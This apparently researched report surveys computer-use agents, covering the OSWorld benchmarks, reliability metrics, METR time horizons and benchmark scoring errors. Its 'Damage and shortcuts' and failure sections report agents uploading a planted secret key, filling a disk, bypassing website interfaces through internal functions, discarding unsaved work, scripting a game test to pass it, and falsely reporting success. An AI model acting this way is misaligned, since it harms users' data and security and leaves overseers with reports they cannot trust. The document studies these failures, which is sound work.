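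RPA companies have started selling agents themselves. UiPath, one of the best known, announced in January 2026 that its Screen Agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had taken first place on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. In the press release, a SimpleTire manager who had only had an early look at the technology said he hoped it would reduce maintenance.

An agent's flexibility can also hide a fault. A script that can't find the Amount box usually stops with an error, which tells someone the claim didn't go through. An agent may choose a box with a similar name and carry on. To avoid this, a company could have an agent write the script once, check it, then replay it without a model until the site changes.

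### From the first betas to built-in browsers

Anthropic released computer use as a beta for developers in October 2024. OpenAI followed with its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) presents OpenAI's agent as an example of the shift from text-only tests to pixel-level control.

Computer use has since become an ordinary feature of general models. Google first offered it in a separate version of Gemini 2.5, then built it into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Developers can now combine computer use with the model's other tools, such as search and maps.

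Products in 2026 also let the agent work alongside the user. In July, OpenAI added a built-in browser to the ChatGPT desktop app, along with computer use that runs in the background across the user's programs and can be part of a scheduled task. At the same time, OpenAI began retiring Atlas, its separate browser.

Anthropic gave Cowork its own browser on 26 August. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, it opens in a side panel, where Claude can fill in a form or work through a portal that has no connector while the user does something else. This is convenient, but the user may not be watching when a click goes wrong.

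The agent also needs access to the user's accounts. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that Claude can't use the logins in a user's ordinary browser unless the user imports them. Users can also sign in to a site inside Claude's browser, and Claude can then use that account in later sessions on the same computer. Alternatively, a Chrome extension lets Claude work in the user's own browser, with accounts that are already signed in.

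### The original OSWorld

Xie and colleagues published OSWorld in April 2024. It has 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in real programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Of these tasks, 101 need more than one program. Each task starts partway through a piece of work, with files in place and windows open. Nine computer science students took more than three months to build and check the tasks.

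A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether any remain in the browser. The agent can take any route to the right result, which is fairer than requiring a fixed sequence of clicks. But checking the final state doesn't measure how much time the agent wasted, and it misses any damage in places the script doesn't examine.

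Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the program doesn't have. The agent gets credit for these only if it reports that the task can't be done.

Computer science students completed 72.36% of the same tasks, while the best agent completed 12.24%. The students had basic computer skills but hadn't used these programs before, so their score is a baseline for newcomers. Someone who works in LibreOffice every day would probably do better. The agents gave inaccurate coordinates, repeated actions that hadn't worked and made mistakes when unexpected windows appeared.

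### OSWorld-Verified and newer scores

On 28 July 2025, the OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified, which repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty. The benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that gave feedback or helped with the fixes. It also lets testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so a score may be out of 361 or 369 tasks. The site lists the team's own test results separately from those that companies report themselves.

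*OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The Decoder reports 83.4%, a difference of less than one task, and lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%.

The rise from 12% to 83.5% is too large to be a measurement artifact, but the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark and were measured under different conditions. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, half the average number that leading agents later used. They thought 15 steps were enough for most tasks, so the limit probably explains only a small part of the rise. The human baseline also comes from the original version, so it is hard to say how far ahead of people an agent scoring 83.5% is.

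*OSWorld 2.0* argues that such scores overstate progress because the tasks are short and rarely involve more than one or two programs. Results on OSWorld-Pro from September 2026 give this view some support. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, not far below its score on the older benchmark, and the newer Opus 5 reached 75.7%. But MiniMax M3, which had scored 75.2% on OSWorld, scored 28.9%. A good score on OSWorld therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can handle longer tasks in less familiar programs. A language model judged the OSWorld-Pro results, and its verdicts on whether a subgoal had been completed matched human verdicts in 94.1% of cases.

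For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are so much longer that the figure can't be compared with the 83.5%.

### After the form is submitted

When a coding agent makes a mistake, a failed test can prompt it to try again. An expense form checks much less. It will probably reject an empty box or an impossible date, but it will accept 41.20 when the correct amount is 14.20. The site then displays the same "Claim submitted" message as it would for a correct claim, so the agent has no indication that it should check the amount.

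The agent could compare the form with the receipt before it clicks Submit. This check would catch a typing error or an amount in the wrong box. It is less reliable if the model misread the receipt, because the model may misread it the same way again.

In OSWorld, a mistake has no lasting effect because the agent works in a virtual machine that the researchers can restore to a saved state. The user of a live website can't restore it this way. Some expense systems, for example, let an employee withdraw a claim until a manager approves it, but after the company has paid, somebody in the accounts department has to correct the mistake.

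Google offers developers an optional setting that makes the agent ask for confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions. Claude asks for permission before it acts on a site for the first time, and automatic checks compare each action with what the user requested. Anthropic still strongly advises against using its browser tools for sensitive information such as financial accounts and medical records, and warns that web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent (prompt injection).

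Permission to use a site does little to prevent a wrong amount, because the user grants it before the agent has filled anything in. The automatic checks may not help either, since an agent that wrongly types 41.20 into the Amount box still appears to be doing what the user asked. To catch the error, somebody would have to compare the completed form with the receipt before the agent clicks Submit.

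## How reliability is measured and why it falls with length

An agent can enter one expense in a few actions, but entering a whole month's claims could take hundreds, and any of them could go wrong. So even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can be unlikely to finish a long job without making one.

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. The original OSWorld tasks take leading agents about 30 steps, while those in OSWorld 2.0 can take hundreds.

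| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.93% | 98% | 80% |

To complete 318 steps 80% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 1,400 steps. The formula fits an early observation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

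### Adding repair

The formula treats every error as fatal, but agents fix many of their own mistakes, as when the agent noticed the amount in the Merchant box and retyped it. Let *r* be the share of errors that the agent, a test or a human reviewer catches and fixes in time. A step then ruins the task only if it goes wrong and nobody fixes it, so the probability of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))^*n*.

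With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, the agent completes 318 steps about 73% of the time, up from 4%. Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as making one-tenth as many errors. Repairs add only about ten steps if the agent makes about three errors and spends three extra steps on each.

The value of *r* is higher for code with good tests than for an expense form that accepts any plausible amount. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. These correspond to a higher *p* and a higher *r* in the formula.

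### Where the formula goes wrong

Steps aren't equally difficult. Suppose 29 steps always succeed and one succeeds half the time. The agent completes the task 50% of the time, but the average success rate per step is 98.3%, and putting that average into the formula gives 60%. A single hard step, such as dragging an object to an exact position, can lower the task's success rate more than all the easy clicks around it.

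Errors are also correlated. If an agent entering forty receipts has an independent 1% chance of misreading each date, it will get at least one wrong in about a third of batches. But if it has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the date format and applying the mistake to every receipt, 99% of batches will be correct and the other 1% will have every date wrong. The agent is also less likely to fix the second kind of error, because it would check its work with the same misunderstanding.

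Some errors don't affect the result. An agent that opens the wrong menu and closes it again wastes two steps, but the claim is still correct. The formula shows how quickly small risks add up, but it can't predict a particular agent's success rate on a particular job.

### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Most benchmarks report an average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task today would complete it again tomorrow. Researchers therefore run the same task several times and use one of two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits work where a successful attempt is easy to identify, such as code with a reliable test. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. It matters more for work that has to be right every time, such as a monthly expense report.

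Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures:

| | Agent A: every task succeeds 80% of the time | Agent B: four tasks in five always succeed, the fifth never does |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

Agent B is easier to manage because a company can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, while agent A may fail any task on any day.

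To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for the task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. They then average over all the tasks. If an agent gets an expense claim right in four runs out of five, there are ten ways to pick two of the runs, and in six of them both runs succeeded. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 60%.

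The estimate for a single task is very unstable when there are few runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 17%. Another ten runs might produce nine successes and an estimate of 20%, or ten successes and an estimate of 100%. The estimates average 17% over many sets of runs, so the method works for a large benchmark but is unreliable for a single task.

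Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially between the models released in early 2024 and those released in mid-2026, but consistency improved little. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Most models coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out, but many were still sensitive to a rewording of the same request. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results.

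An agent can also fail consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. On another group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task in all three attempts, and the same failures recurred, so running those tasks again would not have helped much.

### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

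*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied the causes of inconsistency on 361 OSWorld tasks. In ten attempts at each task, GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

In their main experiments, the researchers ran each task three times under each set of conditions. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and used three smaller models for some of the work. They compared results task by task, because the average can stay the same when many tasks improve and as many get worse. McNemar's test counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in every run, and compared how many tasks became solved with how many stopped being solved. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also picked up smaller changes, such as two successes instead of one.

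They looked at three possible causes: chance, unclear instructions and changes of plan.

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Removing this randomness raised pass^3 for two of the three small models, from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. None of the three became fully consistent. In a separate experiment, changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the wallpaper, cursor size and time zone, lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by less, and Kimi's hardly changed.

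Clearer instructions helped more. One task's instruction was "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean for the open document or for all future ones. GPT-5 reasonably changed the open document, but the checking script tested the setting for future documents. The researchers tried rewriting the instructions before the agent started, and separately let agents retry up to five times after a failure. In some retries the agent learned only that it had failed, while in others a simulated user explained what was wrong.

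| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The first row also shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5's average success rate with the original instructions was 57.6%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^3 would have been only 19%.

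These gains are probably larger than an office could expect. The model that rewrote the instructions could read the checking script, and the simulated user also had information from the checker. Some rewrites changed the task to fit a faulty check. One task asked for five addresses, but its script accepted only three, so the new instructions asked for three. A real user might not know that an attempt had failed, let alone why. Still, confusion like that in the font example happens at work, and an agent could often avoid it by asking a question first.

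The last cause was that an agent may choose a good plan in one run and a fragile one in the next. Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers gave each agent a plan based on its earlier successes and failures, then revised the plan after more runs. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. This method also required knowing which earlier runs had succeeded.

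### METR's time horizons

Agents are hard to compare by step count, because one may need 50 actions for a task that takes another 100. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. This is different from the time the agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

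METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates success to the human time. The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

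The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. If success fell with human time the way it falls with steps in the *p*^*n* formula, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The measured 27 minutes is much lower, which suggests that length explains only part of a task's difficulty.

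GPT-5's results also show that a 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate has nothing to do with reliable performance. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly, because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extrapolating the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

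### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. By 2026, the best models were solving some of the longest tasks in the set, and too few hard tasks remained to show where they would fail. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

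The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon estimate. METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

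The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

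METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

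### From software tasks to office work

Most tasks in METR's established set involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Office work often depends on earlier conversations and on what colleagues want, and people may disagree about whether a finished report is good. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

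METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An accountant who knows the company's books might do an equivalent job much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of that accountant's work.

Even within AI research, agents succeed less often on real work than the horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like these that projections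 based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI and METR use different tasks and estimate human time differently, but the gap is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to a workplace.

Mistakes may also matter more in office work than in METR's tests. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent that breaks a program during a test can usually fix it and still pass, but one that pays the wrong supplier has already failed. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests.

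## What happens on desktop tasks that take hours

The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes each, so even a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent can do an afternoon's work. *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong published in June 2026, tests agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent at launch completed about one task in five.

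### How OSWorld 2.0 works

The benchmark has 108 tasks, covering office work as well as jobs like video editing, 3D design and music notation. The research team devised about 90% of them, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and its own work experience. Two people estimated a time range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, so the times are rougher than the ones METR records.

Live websites change and can't be reset between runs, so the researchers built or hosted 31 web services, including a mail service modelled on Gmail and a copy of an online bank. Each task starts with files, messages and account records already in place. The instructions don't list every fact, so the agent often has to work out which of these it needs.

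In ten of the tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In six, something is missing or contradictory, and the agent has to notice this and ask the user. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

After each run, the benchmark checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint that passes, then averages over all tasks. An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 90% and a binary completion of 0%.

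### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a researcher wants to be reimbursed for attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The receipts are in the mail service, the charges are in the bank account, and the travel policy is open in a word processor. The published run goes roughly like this:

- **Step 9:** The agent reads in the policy which account code goes with each kind of cost, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
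- **Steps 97 and 102:** It opens two Airbnb receipts. One lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent has to use the total, $2,353.99.
- **Step 139:** It opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which aren't in any of the emails.
- **Step 249:** It filters the bank transactions and matches two flights and two Airbnb stays to the receipts.
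- **Step 274:** It writes and runs a short program that puts screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
- **Step 290:** It fills in the first page of the new claim.
- **Step 492:** It submits the claim, with five expense lines and the three documents attached.

The run earned 76% of the available credit. It still counts as a failure in binary completion because the claim gave the wrong location for a daily allowance and some images were missing from the attachments.

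Somebody in the accounts department could easily miss the wrong location, because the claim looks finished and the amounts match the bank records. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to check the allowance against the policy and where the user stayed, which means repeating part of the agent's work.

### Launch results

Each agent could take up to 500 steps per task. The table shows five of the seven models, each at its highest reasoning setting. The first three could send several actions in one step, while the other two sent one at a time.

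| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 185,900 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 70,800 | $2.40 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, although Opus wrote four times as many tokens. Opus completed more tasks, so its extra work went mainly into finishing tasks that GPT-5.5 left incomplete. GPT-5.5's completion rate stayed near 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

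The cost per task also understates the cost of a completed task, because failed attempts cost money too. Dividing the cost per task by the completion rate gives about $351 per completed task for Opus 4.8, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7. These figures exclude the time a person would need to check which attempts succeeded.

### Newer scores

Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark, lists a top binary completion rate of 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. That is a clear rise from 20.6%, but Steel.dev warns that its entries use different benchmark releases, step limits and graders, and that some come from the companies selling the models.

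Partial scores have passed 75% on the same tracker. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly a partial score too, since it is more than twice the best binary score. OpenAI also estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 65.7%.

Astra's partial score of 72.6% includes credit for tasks it didn't finish, so it isn't the share of tasks completed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts OSWorld 2.0 results by binary completion, which counts only finished tasks, and includes both scores in its downloadable data. Binary completion is the more useful figure for someone who wants to hand over a whole job. Someone who plans to finish the work themselves would learn more from the partial score, although it doesn't measure how long finding and fixing the mistakes would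 take.

### Where the runs went wrong

The agents could usually operate the programs. On long tasks, they more often lost track of what the user wanted or what had changed since they started.

In one task, the agent reviews purchase requests under rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later she raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier, so the agent has to revisit decisions that were correct when it made them. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed the late approval of one request. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

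Agents also lost instructions given at the start, such as a required file format or naming rule. The paper attributes part of this to agents keeping facts only in their running text, which the harness may shorten on a long job. An agent could reduce the problem by writing the facts to a file as it finds them.

In another task, a student applying for a US visa document has a bank certificate for $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped before the signature and asked for a new certificate.

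In most runs, the agent declared the job finished too early. GPT-5.5 stopped prematurely or wrongly reported success in 90 of its 108 runs, while a shortage of steps or time seriously limited only one. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 86 and 26. These counts come from labels that GPT-5.5 gave the recorded runs and people then checked.

Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing errors. The agents spent another 9.8% on average checking results, but they seldom acted on what they found. In the expense claim, for example, the agent compared the charges with the bank records and still submitted the wrong location. The low recovery figure doesn't show how much more checking would help, because an agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't recognised.

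Some failures happen because the agents work from screenshots. On one hotel site, an advertisement keeps moving, and by the time the agent has studied a screenshot and clicked, the close button is somewhere else. A person can close the ad easily. Of the tasks that would take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard.

### Do independent step errors explain the failures?

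If every step had the same small risk of a fatal error, the success rate would fall steadily as tasks got longer, as in the *p*^*n* formula. GPT-5.5's results seem to fit this pattern at first. It completed 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, 16.7% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes.

But the success rates don't decline as they would if each minute of work carried the same risk of failure. In that case, the rate at 90 minutes would be the square of the rate at 45 minutes, so a rate of 24% on the shortest tasks would mean at most 6% on tasks of 90 minutes or more. The rate in the middle group was 16.7%. Each group has only about 25 tasks, but Opus 4.7 shows the same pattern, with 20% on the shortest tasks and 16.7% in the middle group. Both models failed too many short tasks for length to be the main explanation.

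If Opus 4.8 had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have passed all 27 in fewer than one in ten million tasks. It actually completed about a fifth of the tasks, so the checkpoints it passed were concentrated in particular tasks.

A Stanford page about the benchmark, also titled *OSWorld 2.0*, supports the same conclusion. It describes a statistical model that gives each agent one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty, with an adjustment for the test conditions. In pairs of one success and one failure, drawn from results not used to fit the model, the model gave the success a higher chance of succeeding 93.7% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably comes from tasks that hardly any agent completes, because their results are easy to predict.

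Independent errors probably explain some of the decline on the longest tasks. But many failures seem to depend on whether a task contains a particular obstacle, such as a changed rule or a fact hidden in an old form. One missed message can also make many later steps wrong, so more accurate clicks would do little to fix the purchase orders.

### Damage and shortcuts

The researchers also checked some of the tasks for harmful side effects that the main score doesn't measure. They used eight automatic checks for problems such as exposed passwords, damaged documents and weakened security settings.

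In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a programming project and upload it to GitLab, a site for sharing code. The researchers had planted a fake secret key in one of the files. The agent saw the key and uploaded the file anyway. It got full marks because the instructions didn't mention the key.

Another agent had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

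The paper also looked for shortcuts in all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about 14% of them, the agent read hidden data from a browser or program. In about 33%, it went around the visible interface, for example by force-quitting a program or calling a website's internal functions. Opus 4.7 did this in 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in 27. Most of the Opus cases involved changes to system settings, some of which may have been harmless.

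GPT-5.5 took such a shortcut on the hotel site. When the moving advertisement got in its way, it searched the site's code, found the internal command that opens the checkout page and sent it directly. It reached the right page and got full marks. But websites put confirmations and warnings on their visible pages, and an agent that bypasses those pages can miss them.

In another run, GPT-5.5 forced the office program LibreOffice to close five times. When a prompt then appeared offering to recover the open document, the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed the choice in a second prompt. The second prompt is meant to stop a person from losing work by accident, but it gives no protection when the agent answers it.

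Agents take these shortcuts partly because coding skills are useful for office work. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code or files in 77 of its 108 runs. This is often faster than clicking, and using a script to assemble the expense attachments was sensible. Working this way becomes risky when the agent changes something that the program would normally protect.

### Moving between operating systems

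OSWorld 2.0 runs only on Linux. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares agents across Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its benchmark has 48 tasks per platform, plus 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. The phone's screen appears in a window on the desktop, so the agent can use both devices with the same mouse and keyboard.

The tasks include shopping, banking and booking trips. The researchers built 18 of the apps so they could control the accounts and data, and 180 of the 300 tasks use at least one of those apps. Agents see only screenshots, and a task counts as completed only if the final state is right.

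Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average of any model, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. The three leading models did better than people on Linux but much worse on Apple's systems. The best model score was 41.7% on iOS, where people scored about 75%, and 54.2% on macOS, where people scored about 80%.

The tasks differ between systems, but the human scores show that the Apple tasks weren't unusually hard for people. Shen and colleagues mention phone controls such as spinning date wheels as one difficulty. The harness also sends clicks differently to each system, so the models may not account for the whole gap. A company whose staff use Macs should still be wary of results from Linux, which most benchmarks in this area use.

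OS-Omni tasks take people an average of 68 actions but only about 200 seconds, not hours, so the agents' high scores on them don't conflict with their low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0.

### When the agent can ask the user

Only six tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require the agent to ask the user something. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has 152 tasks built around conversations with a user and 386 standard tasks in which all the instructions come at the start. Its tasks use 11 programs, including professional software for images, video, sound and 3D work.

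The standard tasks have three levels of difficulty: a single operation, two to four connected operations, and long jobs that take more than 50 steps. In the interactive tasks, a language model plays the user and can send a new message at three points:

- when the agent asks a question;
- after a set number of steps, as if the user were interrupting;
- when the agent reports that it has finished, so the user can ask for corrections or more work.

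Kimi K2.6 scored highest on the standard tasks, with 33.8% to GPT-5.4's 31.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the interactive ones, with 27.6% to Kimi's 25.7%. Each task counts as a pass or a fail, based on the final state of the computer. The researchers made the interactive tasks from the harder standard ones, so the lower interactive scores don't show that talking to a user makes agents worse.

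The agents rarely asked for clarification on their own, which limits how much a user who only answers questions can help. In the tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, agents improved a lot when a simulated user volunteered an explanation of what they had done wrong after a failure. In DeskCraft and at work, however, the agent often has to realise that it needs help.

Results also varied between runs. On a sample of the standard tasks, Kimi completed 28.7% with one attempt and 45.6% at least once in six attempts. For the interactive tasks, these figures were 27.0% and 38.8%. A user who can recognise a good result would gain from running the agent several times, but on a long job they may have to inspect six versions of a video or report.

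### How many failures are scoring errors?

Some failures in these benchmarks may be scoring mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, published in July 2026, re-examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

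They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected its work. In the other 7, the task was broken, so the failure was not evidence of the agent's ability. Another 5 runs were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
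| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One OSWorld task asked the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into search engines that were down and tests meant to block bots.

All 23 errors made the agents look worse than they were, but the researchers reviewed no runs that had passed, so they could not have found errors in the other direction. The benchmarks may also have accepted bad work. The samples are small, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that all of them judged, the share of the benchmarks' verdicts that each reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

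The study didn't examine OSWorld 2.0, but its error rate gives an idea of how much checker errors could affect scores there. If the checkers had wrongly rejected 10.7% of Opus 4.8's failed tasks, its true binary completion would be about 29% instead of 20.6%. Binary completion is especially sensitive to such errors because one wrongly failed checkpoint fails the whole task. With 27 checkpoints, an error rate of 0.4% at each would fail about a tenth of perfect runs.

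OSWorld 2.0 shows signs of this problem. Opus 4.7 handled the visa application correctly but lost credit because of how the checker compared the answers. Labels on the recorded runs also mark a possible mismatch with the scoring or the test environment in 31 to 43% of runs, depending on the model. That category includes expired logins and environments that reset themselves, so it isn't an estimate of wrong verdicts. Before release, the researchers had tried to remove scoring errors by having two people complete each task and by checking trial runs from several agents.

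Wrongly failed checkpoints probably don't explain most of the low completion rate. In the paper's analysis of four models, the median score among runs that earned any credit was 44%, so at least half of those runs missed far more than one or two checkpoints. Some passes were also questionable. One task used a browser game to test whether an agent could react to a moving screen, but GPT-5.5 passed it by adding a script that played the game.

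The July study also supports the paper's account of why agents fail. Among the 122 genuine failures, 39.3% came from poor checking or ignored feedback, and 35.2% from poor planning. Only 13.9% came from badly executed actions, such as clicking in the wrong place. The most common single fault was repeating an action that had no effect, as when one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results".

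## How a packaged workflow is built

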